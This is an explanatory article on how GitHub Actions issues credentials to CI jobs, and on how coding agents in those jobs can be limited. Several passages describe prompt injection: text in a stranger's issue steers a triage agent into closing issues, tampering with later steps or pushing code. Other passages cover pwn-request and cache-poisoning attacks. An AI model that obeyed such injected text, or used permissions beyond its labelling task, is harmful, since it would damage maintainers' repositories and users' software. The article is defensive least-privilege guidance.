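# CI job tokens and OIDC federation as models for coding-agent credentials

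## What a CI job is and why it needs credentials

Continuous integration (CI) is the practice of automatically building and testing a software project every time somebody changes its code. When a change arrives, a CI system starts a machine, copies the code onto it and runs commands that the project's maintainers wrote in advance. Many projects also use the system to publish the finished package for download or to install the new version on a company's servers. These tasks change things outside the machine, and the services involved accept a change only from a program that presents a credential, meaning a password, key or token that shows it has permission.

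A CI system has to give credentials to programs that run unattended. Maintainers can store a permanent key for every run to use, or the system can create a credential that expires after one run. GitHub Actions, the CI system of the code-hosting site GitHub, supports both. Since about 2025, developers have also been running coding agents, programs in which a language model picks the next command, in these jobs. The agents use the same credentials as the fixed scripts before them. Unlike a script, an agent may do things its author didn't write, and it is far from clear how much of the CI arrangement still works for it.

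### The parts of a workflow

Suppose a small team maintains a public code library in a GitHub repository (a project's files and the history of every change to them) called octo/widgets. The team has automated two tasks. Whenever somebody opens an issue, which is GitHub's name for a bug report or request, a coding agent reads it and adds a label such as "bug" or "question". Whenever the team marks a new version of the library, a script builds the release, publishes it to a package registry (the public service from which other programmers install it), and deploys the project's demo site to Amazon's cloud, AWS.

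GitHub calls each of these automations a workflow. A workflow is a file in the repository's `.github/workflows` directory that contains one or more jobs and the trigger that starts them. GitHub's own examples include labelling new issues and deploying at each release, so the octo/widgets team's automations are typical. The choice of trigger determines who can start a job. A trigger can be a push of new code, a new issue, a time of day, or somebody starting the workflow by hand. It can also be a pull request (a proposal to merge a set of changes), which on a public repository may come from a stranger working in their own copy of the code (a fork).

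Each job runs on one machine, called the runner. GitHub rents out Linux, Windows and macOS virtual machines as runners and supplies a fresh one for each job, though organizations can also connect their own machines. Jobs run in parallel unless one is configured to depend on another. In the release workflow, for instance, the publishing job waits for the build job.

A job consists of steps, which run in order by default, although GitHub now lets users run selected steps at the same time. The steps share a machine, so one step can use files that an earlier one left behind. Each step either runs a shell script or calls an action, a reusable program that the step identifies by name and version. Actions do common chores such as fetching the code, installing a compiler or logging in to a cloud provider, and outsiders write many of them. When the octo/widgets release job calls an outsider's action,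 that person's code runs on the same machine as the team's own commands and any credentials the job has there.

### Stored keys and credentials made for one job

A fresh runner has no credentials for AWS or the package registry. Traditionally, a maintainer provides them as stored secrets. For AWS, the maintainer creates an access key, saves it under a name in the repository's GitHub settings, and refers to that name in the workflow file. GitHub fills in the value when the job runs. In a repository owned by an organization, anyone with write access can add a secret this way.

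GitHub's *Secrets* describes three levels at which secrets can be stored. An organization can share a secret with all its repositories or a chosen list of them, a single repository can keep its own, and so can an environment, which is a named deployment target such as "production". Maintainers can require reviewers for an environment, and a job then cannot access that environment's secrets until one of the reviewers approves. At every level, a workflow can read a secret only if its file names it, so the labelling agent at octo/widgets does not receive the AWS key just because the release workflow uses it. This limit holds only as long as untrusted people cannot edit the workflow files.

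A stored key is risky because it stays valid for so long. AWS accepts it from whoever presents it, on any machine, until somebody revokes it. If a faulty step prints the key on Monday, a thief can use it from a laptop on Friday, after the runner is gone. Deleting the key from GitHub removes only a copy, so the key still works. Anthropic warns about this in the setup instructions for its own coding agent, which explain that deleting the repository secret does not retire the credential and that the user must also delete the key at the provider.

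A credential made for one job avoids most of these problems. GitHub creates a new job token at the start of every job, and the token works only for that repository and for a limited time. It is useful mainly within GitHub, and AWS does not accept it. For outside services, the job uses OpenID Connect (OIDC). GitHub issues the job a signed statement identifying its workflow and repository, and AWS checks the statement against a rule the team set up beforehand, then grants temporary access. The team never copies an AWS key into GitHub. GitHub's *OpenID Connect* describes the temporary cloud token as valid for a single job, after which it expires automatically, so no one has to remember to replace it.

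A short credential lifetime limits what a thief can do later, but it does much less to limit what a program can do during the job. If the job's AWS credential allows deleting the production database, a faulty or malicious step can delete it in seconds, whether the credential lasts an hour or ten years. To prevent that, the team has to rely on narrow permissions. These matter more for agents than for scripts, because a script's maintainers can read beforehand what it will do.

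### Coding agents inside jobs

Not every job that involves a language model is an agent job. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions*, separate actions that merely send text to a model and return its answer from actions in which the model can edit files, run shell commands, post comments or apply labels. They examined 1,033 actions that looked AI-related and counted 160 of the agentic kind and 572 of the plainer kind; the rest used no language model. (They did the sorting with a language model's help, so the split is approximate.)

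The simplest common task is triage, the first sorting of new issues. GitHub's *Meet the Workflows* (2026) gives a complete example. The agent starts when someone opens or reopens an issue and has five minutes to run. It looks for issues without labels, studies each one in the context of the code, chooses a label, and explains the choice in a comment to the person who wrote the issue. The workflow file gives the agent read permission on issues and a list of seven labels it may add. The agent can still choose the wrong label, such as marking a bug as a question, but it cannot add a label outside the list. The comment is harder to restrict because it is free text.

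Agents also review pull requests. The sample workflow in OpenAI's *Codex GitHub Action* starts whenever somebody opens or updates a pull request. The Codex agent reads the proposed code, and a second job posts the agent's review as a comment. According to Google's *Meet your new AI coding teammate*, the company used its Gemini agent for both triage and review on the agent's own repository before releasing it. Anthropic's Claude Code can also write code itself and push it to the repository when a developer mentions @claude under an issue.

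Fixing failing tests shows the effect of credential choices most clearly. OpenAI's *Use Codex CLI to automatically fix CI failures* (2025) described a workflow that started after a failed test run. A single job installed the project's dependencies, let Codex edit the code, ran the tests again and opened a pull request. The job could write to the repository throughout, and every step could read the OpenAI key. OpenAI has since archived the recipe with a warning not to copy this layout. In the version it now recommends, the agent does the same work, but its job can only read the repository. That job saves the proposed fix as a patch (a file listing the edits), and a separate job applies the patch and opens the pull request.

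All of these agents need a credential that ordinary CI jobs do not, because the model runs on the provider's servers and the job must identify a paying customer to call it. Anthropic's quick setup stores an API key or a subscription token as a repository secret, and OpenAI's instructions also start with a stored key. Anthropic also supports the newer method, in which its action exchanges the workflow's OIDC token for access to the model, so the repository needs no permanent key. Customers who use the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud can do the same there.

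The maintainers also have to decide who may trigger the agent. By default, both Anthropic and OpenAI refuse to start a run for a user who lacks write access to the repository. This suits a team that wants help with its own code, but maintainers have to relax it for triage because the people who open issues on a public project are mostly outsiders. The labelling workflow that Wang and colleagues adapted from OpenAI's Codex repository accepts every GitHub user, and octo/widgets would have to do the same.

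Letting an agent read issues written by strangers exposes it to prompt injection, in which the agent treats text in the material it reads as instructions. When an agent is asked to read an issue and choose a label, the maintainers' instructions and the stranger's text both reach the model as ordinary language, so the agent may carry out a command contained in the issue. CI systems already had a related weakness, script injection, in which an attacker inserts text where the shell will execute it. Wang and colleagues point out that script injection depends on correct syntax, whereas an attacker who wants to steer an agent only has to be persuasive. OpenAI advises maintainers to clean up text from issues and pull requests before Codex reads it, and to check for hidden passages.

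Running coding agents in CI jobs is no longer a niche practice. *GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) used GitHub's code search in September 2026 to count the workflow files that name the three main agent actions. It found roughly 30,300 for Anthropic's Claude Code, 2,200 for OpenAI's Codex and 1,600 for Google's Gemini CLI. The study also ran prompt injection attacks against live workflows, and at least one serious attack succeeded against each provider tested.

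These file counts don't measure how often a workflow runs, or whether it still runs. One file can name two of the actions, and one repository can hold several files. Wang and colleagues found 13,392 workflows that use AI-assisted actions of all kinds, spread across 10,792 repositories, or about 1.2 per repository. If the Claude Code files are spread in the same way, they belong to about 24,000 repositories. That is a rough guess from a different sample, and it excludes companies' private code.

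### What the two workflows need

For most entries on its list, the octo/widgets team can choose between a stored key and a credential made for the job, provided the service the job connects to supports the exchange.

| Workflow | Task | As a stored secret | Made for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | Add a label and comment on the issue | Not needed | Job token with write permission on issues |
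| Triage | Call the language model | The provider's API key | Temporary access through OIDC |
| Release | Fetch the code and create the release on GitHub | Not needed | Job token with write permission on repository contents |
| Release | Publish the package | A publishing token from the registry | Temporary access through OIDC |
| Release | Deploy to AWS | An AWS access key | Temporary access through OIDC |

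The triage workflow has the weaker credentials, but it takes input from anyone with a GitHub account. The release workflow can replace the software that every user of the library installs, but it works only on code the team has already accepted. As long as the team keeps the two sets of credentials apart, a stranger who misleads the labelling agent should cause little more than some wrong labels, a strange comment and perhaps a larger bill from the model provider. The team may be tempted to have the agent fix bugs as well, since it has already read the reports. For the agent to push a fix itself, the triage job needs write permission on the repository's contents, which is where the release workflow gets its code.

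## The GitHub job token, from creation to expiry

The job token, which GitHub calls `GITHUB_TOKEN`, determines whether the triage job at octo/widgets can push code. When a team turns on GitHub Actions, GitHub installs a GitHub App on the repository. A GitHub App is a software identity with its own permissions instead of a person's, and it acts through short-lived credentials called installation tokens. The job token is an installation token. Just before a job begins, GitHub fetches a new token, limits it to the repository that contains the workflow, and gives it to the runner. Each job in a workflow gets its own token, and permissions can differ between jobs.

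A job in octo/widgets can't use its token to change a second repository, even if the same team owns both. To give the job that access, the team has to create a token through its own GitHub App, or a maintainer has to save a personal access token (a key that acts with that person's permissions) as a secret. The personal token is easier to set up, but it is a stored key, so it has the drawbacks that the job token avoids.

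The job token stops working when the job finishes, so its maximum lifetime depends on how long the job can run. On GitHub's own runners, a job and its token can last six hours. On a self-hosted runner (a machine the team connects itself), a job can last five days, but GitHub refreshes the token for only 24 hours. A longer job needs another credential. If octo/widgets gives its labelling job five minutes, as GitHub's sample triage workflow does, the token works for about that long. A short time limit is also worth setting for security, because it restricts how long a malicious program can keep the token valid by prolonging the job.

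### What the permissions block grants

GitHub introduced the `permissions` block in April 2021. Before then, a workflow file couldn't narrow the token's permissions, and the token could write to many parts of the repository unless the job came from a fork's pull request. The block lists scopes, each covering one part of what GitHub stores. For example, `contents` covers code and releases, and `issues` covers issues and their comments. Most scopes accept the values `read`, `write` and `none`.

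A few scopes don't offer both `read` and `write`. In 2026 GitHub added `vulnerability-alerts`, which accepts only `read` or `none` and lets a workflow see warnings about insecure dependencies without any broader access. The `id-token` scope accepts only `write` or `none`. Setting `id-token: write` lets a job request an OIDC token, a signed statement that a cloud provider exchanges for temporary access, but doesn't let the job write to the repository.

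When a `permissions` block names any scope, GitHub sets every scope it leaves out to `none`, except `metadata`, which always stays at `read`. A maintainer of a private repository can therefore accidentally remove a job's permission to fetch the code by adding a block that contains only `issues: write`. An empty block, `permissions: {}`, leaves only `metadata: read`. Maintainers can put a block at the top of the file, where it applies to every job, or inside one job, where it replaces the top-level block for that job.

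For the octo/widgets labelling job, the block could look like this:

```yaml
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: write
  id-token: write
```

The first line lets the job fetch the code but not push changes. The agent needs the code to judge a bug report in context. The second line lets the job add a label and post a comment. The third lets it request an OIDC token and exchange that for access to the language model. If the team stores the model provider's API key as a secret instead, it can leave out the third line.

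The second line, `issues: write`, allows more than the task requires. GitHub has no scope for labelling alone, so the job can also close issues, rewrite their text and delete comments. The permissions block therefore can't limit the job to the seven labels permitted in GitHub's sample workflow. GitHub Agentic Workflows, the tool behind that sample, gives the agent a read-only token by default and adds a separate job to make the changes.

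A workflow with no permissions block gets the repository's default, which is either permissive or restricted. The permissive setting gives read and write access to most scopes. The restricted setting gives read access to `contents`, `packages` and `metadata` and nothing else, according to the table in *Permissions for the GITHUB_TOKEN*, a copy of GitHub's documentation. In February 2023, GitHub made the restricted setting the default for new personal repositories, new enterprises, and new organizations that don't belong to an enterprise. It didn't change the setting for existing ones, and a new repository inherits the setting of the organization that owns it. If octo has existed since 2019 and nobody has changed its settings, a repository the team creates tomorrow will start with the permissive default.

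A maintainer who isn't sure which permissions a job received can look them up afterwards, since GitHub lists them in the "Set up job" part of the run's log. (The list leaves out the runtime token, a second credential for GitHub's internal services that the permissions block doesn't govern.)

### How the trigger changes the token

The same permissions block can produce different tokens under different triggers. GitHub's documentation and *Triggers and Privilege* (2026), a guide for people who write workflows, give the following rules for a public repository. "Up to write" means the permissions block or the repository default sets the access level.

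| Trigger | Who can start the job | Where the workflow file comes from | Job token | Stored secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `push` | People with write access | The pushed commit | Up to write | Available |
| `pull_request` from a fork | Anyone | The pull request | Read only | Withheld |
| `pull_request_target` | Anyone who can open a pull request | The default branch | Up to write | Available |
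| `issues`, `issue_comment` | Anyone | The default branch | Up to write | Available |
| `workflow_run` | Another workflow, when it starts or ends | The default branch | Up to write | Available |

The `pull_request` row is strict because GitHub takes the workflow file from the proposed change. A stranger can rewrite the workflow in a fork, open a pull request and have GitHub run the new version. *Securely using pull_request_target* explains that GitHub limits the risk by supplying a read-only token, withholding other secrets and applying approval rules to runs from forks. The permissions block can reduce the token's access further but can't raise it to write unless an administrator has turned on a setting that sends write tokens to pull requests.

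These limits hinder a coding agent that reviews pull requests from forks. Under `pull_request`, the agent can't post its review because the token is read-only. It probably can't call the language model either, because the stored API key is unavailable and the same documentation table lists `id-token` as `none` for forks, which rules out the OIDC exchange. A team that wants agent reviews of outside contributions has to use a trigger with more authority for at least part of the work.

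The `pull_request_target` trigger exists for such jobs. It fires on the same events, but GitHub takes the workflow file from the repository's default branch, where a stranger can't edit it, and supplies the secrets and the stronger token. RunsOn, a company that sells runners, gives the example of a job that labels pull requests according to the files they change. The job reads the list of changed files through GitHub's API and takes its labelling rules from the default branch, without ever downloading the contributor's code.

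Until December 2025, the workflow file could also come from a non-default branch if the pull request targeted that branch. Maintainers would fix a dangerous workflow on the default branch and assume the problem was gone, while an old release branch still held the faulty version. Attackers exploited these old versions. GitHub's *Actions pull_request_target and environment branch protections changes* announced that from 8 December the workflow file would come only from the default branch.

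`workflow_run`, which GitHub introduced in 2020, is another way to give fork contributions some privileged handling. A first workflow tests the pull request with a weak token and saves its results as files. A second workflow then starts with a stronger token, reads the files and posts a comment. This works as long as the second workflow treats the files as untrusted, because a stranger's code may have written them.

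Issue events get less attention than pull requests, but they also let a stranger trigger a workflow that has access to a write token and secrets. This is often harmless for ordinary scripts, because a script that adds a fixed label does the same thing whatever the issue contains. But the labelling agent at octo/widgets is open to prompt injection, so the contents of an issue can change what it does.

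### Pwn requests

A privileged trigger becomes dangerous when the job runs code from the pull request. Suppose the octo/widgets tests need a package from a private registry, and the registry password is a repository secret. The tests fail on contributions from forks because the password is missing. A maintainer changes the trigger to `pull_request_target`, which makes the password available, but now the job tests the default branch instead of the contributor's code. The maintainer then configures `actions/checkout`, GitHub's action for fetching code, to fetch the pull request, and everything appears to work.

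Fetching the code does no harm by itself, but the next step runs the tests, and the contributor may have changed the test script, a build file or a dependency. Any code in those files then runs with access to the repository's secrets and job token. Security researchers call this a "pwn request". GitHub describes it as the root cause of several supply-chain compromises, attacks that spread malicious code to users through the victim's own software.

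Since June 2026, `actions/checkout` has blocked the most common unsafe checkout. Version 7 stops with an error if a `pull_request_target` job tries to fetch the code of a fork's pull request. The check applies whether the workflow names the fork's repository, the pull request's reference or the exact commit. It also covers `workflow_run` jobs if a pull request started the earlier workflow. Pull requests from branches of the same repository still work, as does the ordinary `pull_request` trigger.

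GitHub also announced that it would add the check to all supported older versions on 16 July. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* reported in August that updated older versions did reject these checkouts. Workflows that reference a general version, such as "version 4", get the protection automatically, but those that reference an exact commit of the action have to be upgraded by hand. Careful teams often use an exact commit so that nobody can swap the action's code without their noticing.

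The check covers only code fetched through `actions/checkout`. It doesn't stop a shell command that fetches the same pull request with git, or a job that downloads files from an earlier run and executes them. It also doesn't apply to workflows triggered by `issue_comment`, which matters for coding agents because developers often call one by commenting on a pull request. If the agent's job then fetches a fork's code and runs its tests, version 7 doesn't block it. Maintainers who need a forbidden checkout can turn the check off with the `allow-unsafe-pr-checkout` option, which GitHub named so that reviewers would notice it.

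GitHub is also restricting the `pull_request_target` trigger. In June 2026, it previewed rules that let administrators decide which events may start workflows and which people or bots may cause them. GitHub's *pull_request_target blocked by default December 2* (2026) announces that these rules will block the trigger in public repositories from 2 December, a month later than first planned, after two two-hour trials in November. A public repository can still allow the trigger for chosen workflows, and private repositories are unaffected. The block would stop RunsOn's dangerous test job. It would also stop the harmless labeller until a maintainer makes an exception for it. The change doesn't affect the octo/widgets triage agent, which starts on an issue event.

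For workflows that keep the trigger, GitHub advises treating a contributor's code as data to inspect and never executing it. A maintainer can read a script to check that it follows this rule. The rule is much harder to apply to an agent with a shell, because the agent may decide to run the tests while reading the code.

### Why the token's own events start no workflows

Suppose octo/widgets has another workflow that starts whenever somebody adds the label "bug". If the triage job adds the label using its job token, that workflow doesn't start. GitHub applies this rule to almost everything a job does with its token, because a workflow that runs on every push and also pushes a commit would otherwise restart itself endlessly. The exceptions are `workflow_dispatch` and `repository_dispatch`, events that a program sends specifically to request a run.

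The rule prevents accidents, but it also limits what a misled agent can do. An agent with write permission on contents could use the job token to push a new version tag, but the push wouldn't start the release workflow. This defence is only partial. The agent could still request a run directly if the release workflow accepts one of the dispatch events and the token has permission to send it. And if the agent pushes bad code to the default branch and nobody notices, the next release a maintainer makes will include it.

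The rule used to mean that when a job opened a pull request with its token, the project's tests didn't run on it, and a maintainer could merge the change without realising this. Since June 2026, the tests can run once somebody with write access approves them (GitHub, *Bot-created pull requests can run workflows if approved*, 2026). GitHub requires approval because generated code could otherwise start workflows that have access to sensitive information. Teams can avoid the approval step by opening the pull request with a GitHub App token or a personal access token, but this removes a human check on the agent's code.

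### Where a step can find the token

When a job runs, GitHub replaces the expressions `secrets.GITHUB_TOKEN` and `github.token` in the workflow file with the job token. To let a shell command post a comment, a maintainer usually copies the token into the `GH_TOKEN` environment variable for that step. Every program the step starts inherits the variable. If one of those programs is a coding agent, the commands it chooses to run can also read the token, unless the agent's software removes the variable first.

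GitHub warns that an action can read `github.token` even when the workflow doesn't pass it. Many actions do this for good reasons, using the token as the default value of an input so that users have less to configure. Because maintainers can't rely on withholding the token, GitHub advises them to limit its permissions.

The token may also be on the runner's disk. By default, `actions/checkout` saves it so that later git commands can push or fetch without logging in again. Version 4 wrote it into `.git/config`, a settings file inside the project folder. According to actsense's security guide *Unsafe Checkout*, any third-party action later in the job can read it there. A job that saved the whole project folder as a build artifact could also include the token by accident.

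Version 6 moved the token to a separate file in the runner's temporary folder, so saving the project folder no longer captures it. The tests in *Persist creds to a separate file*, the code change that moved the token, check that `.git/config` contains only a pointer to the new file. Later steps can still follow that pointer, as git must in order to push. Setting `persist-credentials: false` prevents the action from leaving the token behind at all. The octo/widgets triage job never pushes, so the team loses nothing by using this setting.

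Removing these copies makes the token harder to find by accident, but the token still has the same permissions in every step of a job. A maintainer can write a `permissions` block for a whole workflow or one job, but GitHub has no such setting for a single step. Outside tools attempt to limit permissions by step. If the last step of the triage job needs `issues: write` to post a comment, the agent can use that permission too, as can an outside action that the team added only to install a compiler.

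To give the agent fewer permissions, the team has to move it into its own job. At octo/widgets, the first job could hold `contents: read` and `id-token: write`, run the agent, and save its chosen label and comment to a file. A second job with `issues: write` would then run a short script that checks the label against the permitted list and posts the label and comment. A stranger who misleads the agent could still get the wrong label or an odd comment onto the issue, but the agent would have no token that could close issues or delete other people's comments.

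## How much authority public workflows declare and use

Most public projects take less care with permissions than splitting the triage job in two requires. Researchers have tried to measure the problem in three studies. The first found that 99.8% of workflows were overprivileged, the second that 71.2% had no permissions block, and the third that 46.3% of jobs were overprivileged. Each study counted something different, so the falling percentages don't show progress.

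### Workflows without a permissions block

*Characterizing the Security of Github CI Workflows* (Koishybayev, Nahapetyan and colleagues, 2022) gives the highest figure for overprivileged workflows. The researchers collected 447,238 workflows from 213,854 repositories and considered a workflow overprivileged if its token could write to the repository, because most CI tasks only need to read the code. Only about 900 workflow files (0.2%) had a `permissions` field, and the researchers counted the other 99.8% as having write access. Of those 900, only 62% limited the token to reading.

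The timing explains much of this result. The researchers chose repositories from a public record of GitHub events that ended in July 2021, and GitHub had introduced the permissions block only that April. GitHub also gave administrators a setting that made read-only access the default, but a workflow file doesn't show whether anyone has turned it on. The sample probably also over-represented workflows that write, because the researchers found repositories by searching for events caused by the bot account that workflows use, and a workflow that only ran tests was less likely to cause one. Some of the 99.8% must have needed write access, but the researchers didn't check which.

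Abrokwah and Ghaleb (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows*, checked a random sample of 382 workflow files against ten rules of good practice. The sample came from 27,863 files in 7,668 Java, Python and C++ projects, each with at least ten stars and 50 past workflow runs. In 71.2% of the sampled files, they found no permissions block for the workflow or for any job. The share in the full collection is probably within five percentage points of that. It was highest in the sample for C++ projects, at 83.3%, and lowest for Java projects, at 63.2%. They also found that 96.3% of the workflows set no time limit on their jobs, so their job tokens can last as long as GitHub allows.

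Abrokwah and Ghaleb write that GitHub gives the token write access to everything when a workflow has no permissions block. That was the default in 2021, but GitHub changed it in 2023, and repositories in newer organizations now usually start with a read-only token. The sample could include any repository created before 2025, so it probably mixes both defaults. The 71.2% is therefore the share of workflows that rely on the default, not the share that have write access they don't need.

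The two researchers also say their result agrees with the 99.8% from "a smaller earlier dataset", though that dataset was about 16 times as large as their full collection.

### Jobs whose steps need different permissions

In *Granite*, Moazen, Ahmadian and Balliu (2025) studied jobs instead of workflows. The current version of their paper uses 12,915 jobs collected in October 2026 from GitHub's most-starred repositories. They report 500 workflows, which would average about 26 jobs each, but Abrokwah and Ghaleb found a median of one job per workflow, so 500 may be the number of repositories. For each action a job used, they looked up the permissions it needs in a public database maintained by the security company StepSecurity. They counted a job as overprivileged if any step would receive a permission that it doesn't need but another step does.

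The octo/widgets triage job fails this test even with a carefully written permissions block. Its checkout step only needs to read the code, but it also receives `issues: write`, which the team added for the step that posts the comment. Moving the agent into a separate job would still fail the test, because the checkout step in that job receives `id-token: write`, which it doesn't use.

The researchers worked out the narrowest permissions block each job could have, then checked whether it still gave any step more access than that step needed. They did not examine the permissions the workflows declared. The 46.3% figure therefore mostly reflects GitHub's decision to set permissions by job, and is weak evidence of how careful maintainers are.

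The figure also depends on how much the database covers. It had no usable information for more than a fifth of the jobs, and for another 3,816 it covered only one step. Of the remaining 6,175 jobs, where it covered at least two steps, 5,986 (97%) were overprivileged. A more complete database would probably raise the headline figure.

On the other hand, many of the extra permissions do no harm. The researchers ran 39 of the overprivileged jobs, and 38 gave at least one step a permission it didn't use. But anyone can already read the code in a public repository, so they recounted without three such read permissions, and only 14 jobs remained. If the whole sample followed the same pattern, the 46.3% would fall to about 17%, though this is a rough guess because the researchers had chosen those jobs to cover many different actions.

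| Study | Sample | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koishybayev and colleagues | 447,238 workflows, from repositories active up to July 2021 | No `permissions` field, taken to mean write access | 99.8% |
| Abrokwah and Ghaleb | 382 workflows from active Java, Python and C++ projects | No permissions block | 71.2% |
| Moazen and colleagues | 12,915 jobs from highly starred repositories, October 2026 | A step would receive a permission that only another step needs | 46.3% |

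The first two results are the easiest to compare, because both measure how often a permissions block is missing. More maintainers almost certainly write one now than in 2021, when the feature was three months old. But the second sample leaves out little-used projects and most programming languages, so the size of the change is uncertain. The two results also don't show how many tokens lost write access, because GitHub's 2023 change reduced the permissions of tokens in new projects without any change to their workflow files. The 46.3% figure isn't comparable with either result, because it would stay the same even if every maintainer wrote a perfect permissions block.

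*Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (2026) compared automated security scanners on 596 workflows and found that they interpreted the same weaknesses differently, so they reported different numbers of problems. A project that switches scanners may therefore appear to improve even if its workflows haven't changed.

### Finding out which permissions a job needs

To write a narrow permissions block, a maintainer has to know what every action in the job does with the token. One way to try to find out is static analysis, which examines an action's source code without running it. StepSecurity built its database this way, and the research tool COSSETER uses the same approach.

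Moazen and colleagues checked COSSETER and the StepSecurity database against the requests that actions made in the 39 jobs. Counting each action once per job gave them 178 cases. COSSETER had data for only 46 of these and matched the observed permissions in 33. The StepSecurity database had data for 123 and matched the observed permissions in 105.

Some of the errors would break a job, as when COSSETER reported that an action needed no permissions because it detected no direct call to GitHub's API. The action pushes a commit by running git as a separate program. COSSETER also listed `actions: write` for GitHub's own action for uploading build artifacts, which would grant too much because that action uploads with a different credential and never needs the permission. Static analysis also can't determine which of an action's features a particular workflow will use. For example, an action that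 opens pull requests needs write access only if the job has changed some files.

GitHub offers a tool, actions-permissions, that instead monitors the job as it runs. OnMSFT (2023) reported its launch in June 2023. Its monitor sends the job's network traffic through a proxy (a program that passes requests on and can inspect them) and records what the job does with its token. Its advisor uses those records to suggest permissions for the job.

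The tool ignores requests for public data. Excluding those requests, Moazen and colleagues found that its results matched their own observations in 27 of 30 jobs. In the other three, it missed a write permission. Two of those jobs uploaded software images to GitHub's container registry, which the tool doesn't monitor, and the third ran an action inside a Docker container, whose traffic bypassed the proxy. A maintainer who copied the suggested permissions would have broken all three jobs. The tool also can't identify which step needs which permission.

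Any method based on observing a job will miss permissions that the job needs but doesn't use during the trial. For example, the octo/widgets release job might open an issue only when a deployment fails. If no deployment fails during the trial, the record won't include `issues: write`, and the job will be unable to report its first failure. Conversely, if an action is already malicious during the trial, its misuse of the token will be recorded as a normal need. Moazen and colleagues therefore advise maintainers to use trusted versions of actions for the trial and to review the result.

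Past runs are a much weaker guide to the permissions a coding agent needs. The triage agent might only add labels for a month, then try to close an issue. It may have found a genuine duplicate, or a stranger may have misled it, but closing the issue requires the same permission either way. Observing past runs can't settle whether the agent should ever close issues, so the team has to decide that in advance.

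### How Granite limits each step

Granite, which Moazen and colleagues built, enforces permissions for each step separately. It is a modified version of GitHub's runner software that a team installs on its own machine. When a job arrives, Granite hands the job token to a controller, a program in a separate container that the steps can't enter. Each step receives a random identifier wherever it would normally find the token. GitHub doesn't accept this identifier, so it is useless without the controller.

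Suppose the octo/widgets team runs its original single triage job under Granite and allows the agent's step to read the code and the issues but not to write. The agent then tries to close an issue:

1. The request goes through a proxy to the controller, along with the stand-in for the agent's step.
2. The controller identifies the step and works out from the type and address of the request that it needs `issues: write`.
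3. It checks the policy for that step, finds only read permission, and returns an error. The refusal also appears in the job's log.

If the agent asks to read the issue instead, the controller swaps the stand-in for the real token and forwards the request. It cancels the stand-in when the step ends and stops any programs the step left running. A later step can't gain extra access by finding an old stand-in on disk, because the controller identifies each step by its network connection. If a step bypasses the proxy, GitHub receives only the stand-in and rejects it.

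The team can first run Granite in observation mode, which allows every request and records the permissions each step uses. After someone reviews the record, it becomes the policy. The controller then blocks any request it can't match to a permission, including all those made through GraphQL, one of GitHub's two main APIs.

To measure the benefit, the researchers examined 42 overprivileged jobs from popular repositories. These jobs had about six steps on average, and every step received write access although only about one needed it. Granite removed write access from about 83.3% of the steps. In five of the jobs, no step used write access during the observed runs. The researchers tested only jobs they had already found to be overprivileged, so an average workflow would probably gain less.

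The researchers also copied ten jobs into a private organization and replaced an action in each with a malicious version. All ten attacks worked on GitHub's ordinary runner, and Granite stopped them all, including several that tried to get around its controls. This is good evidence that the mechanism works, though the same people designed the attacks and the defence.

Granite slowed steps by 7.9% on average when enforcing a policy and by 16.5% in observation mode. The paper's abstract gives a slowdown of 55% per job, a figure probably left over from an earlier version. Of 48 jobs tested for compatibility, 39 ran normally, eight failed with or without Granite, and one failed only under Granite because the job needed direct control of Docker on the host machine.

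For now, a team can use Granite only on runners it operates itself. When the researchers contacted GitHub, its staff acknowledged the value of permissions for single steps, but the company is currently working instead on preventing changes to an action's code after release.

Moazen and colleagues argue that giving every step its own job would be too cumbersome for large workflows. For a small workflow like triage, though, two jobs may still be safer than one job under Granite. Steps in the same job share files, and Granite controls requests to GitHub but not changes to those files. A misled agent could probably rewrite the script that posts the comment, and the next step would then run the altered script with `issues: write`. The agent can't do this if the second job starts on a fresh machine and takes its script from the default branch.

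Granite also protects only the job token. It doesn't restrict stored secrets such as the model provider's API key, and Koishybayev and colleagues showed in 2022 that any step could read every secret its workflow named, including those intended for other steps. It doesn't cover OIDC tokens either, so a compromised step might still obtain cloud access if the job has `id-token: write`.

Granite also can't detect whether a step is using a permission for its intended purpose. If the octo/widgets team gives the agent's step write access to issues so it can add labels, a stranger who misleads the agent can still get it to close every issue in the repository.

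## Cache access and other authority outside the permissions block

Every GitHub job receives a runtime token alongside its job token, and neither a permissions block nor a tool like Granite controls it. Until June 2026, a job that could only read the repository could use its runtime token to save files that a more trusted job would later load and run. An attacker used this method to publish malicious versions of TanStack's packages in May 2026. Somebody had probably used it a few months earlier to steal a publishing token from Cline, whose issue-triage agent gave strangers access.

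### How the cache works

A fresh runner has none of a project's dependencies, so without a cache each job would have to download them all. GitHub's cache saves time by keeping a copy of chosen files between runs. GitHub's *Dependency caching* recommends the cache for files that a job could download or rebuild if the copy disappeared.

Most workflows use the cache through the `actions/cache` action, which needs the path of the folder to save and a key, the name under which GitHub stores the folder. The octo/widgets team might build its key from the runner's operating system and a hash (a short fingerprint) of the lock file, which lists the exact version of every dependency. When the team updates a dependency, the hash changes, and the next job looks for a new cache entry.

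According to GitHub's *Dependency caching reference*, the cache action first looks for an entry whose key matches exactly. If there is none, it looks for an entry whose key begins with the requested key, then tries any shorter `restore-keys` the maintainers have listed. If several entries match a restore key, it takes the newest. If the action found no exact match and the job succeeds, it saves the folder as a new entry at the end of the job.

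Nobody can change a cache entry after a job has saved it. GitHub deletes entries that no job has used for seven days. It also limits the total size of a repository's caches (10 GB by default) and deletes the least recently used entries to stay under that limit.

Each cache entry belongs to a branch, a tag or a pull request. A job searches its own branch's cache first and then the default branch's, but a job on the default branch can't restore files from a feature branch's cache. If a job starts on the ordinary `pull_request` trigger, only later runs for the same pull request can restore the files it saves, so a stranger's pull request can't plant files for the default branch through that trigger.

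Within a branch, however, GitHub doesn't separate one workflow's cache from another's. The octo/widgets triage job runs on the default branch because it starts on an issue event. The release job also searches the default branch's cache, so it can restore files that the triage job saved.

### Why the permissions block doesn't limit the cache

`actions/cache` connects to the cache service with the runtime token. Setting `contents: read` therefore does not limit what a job can save to the cache, as trackr.live's *GitHub Logs the Workflow Run, Not the Cache Write* points out. A reply in an `actions/cache` discussion, reproduced by Lightrun, explains that the permissions block covers repositories, issues and GitHub's other products, while caches and artifacts belong to GitHub Actions itself.

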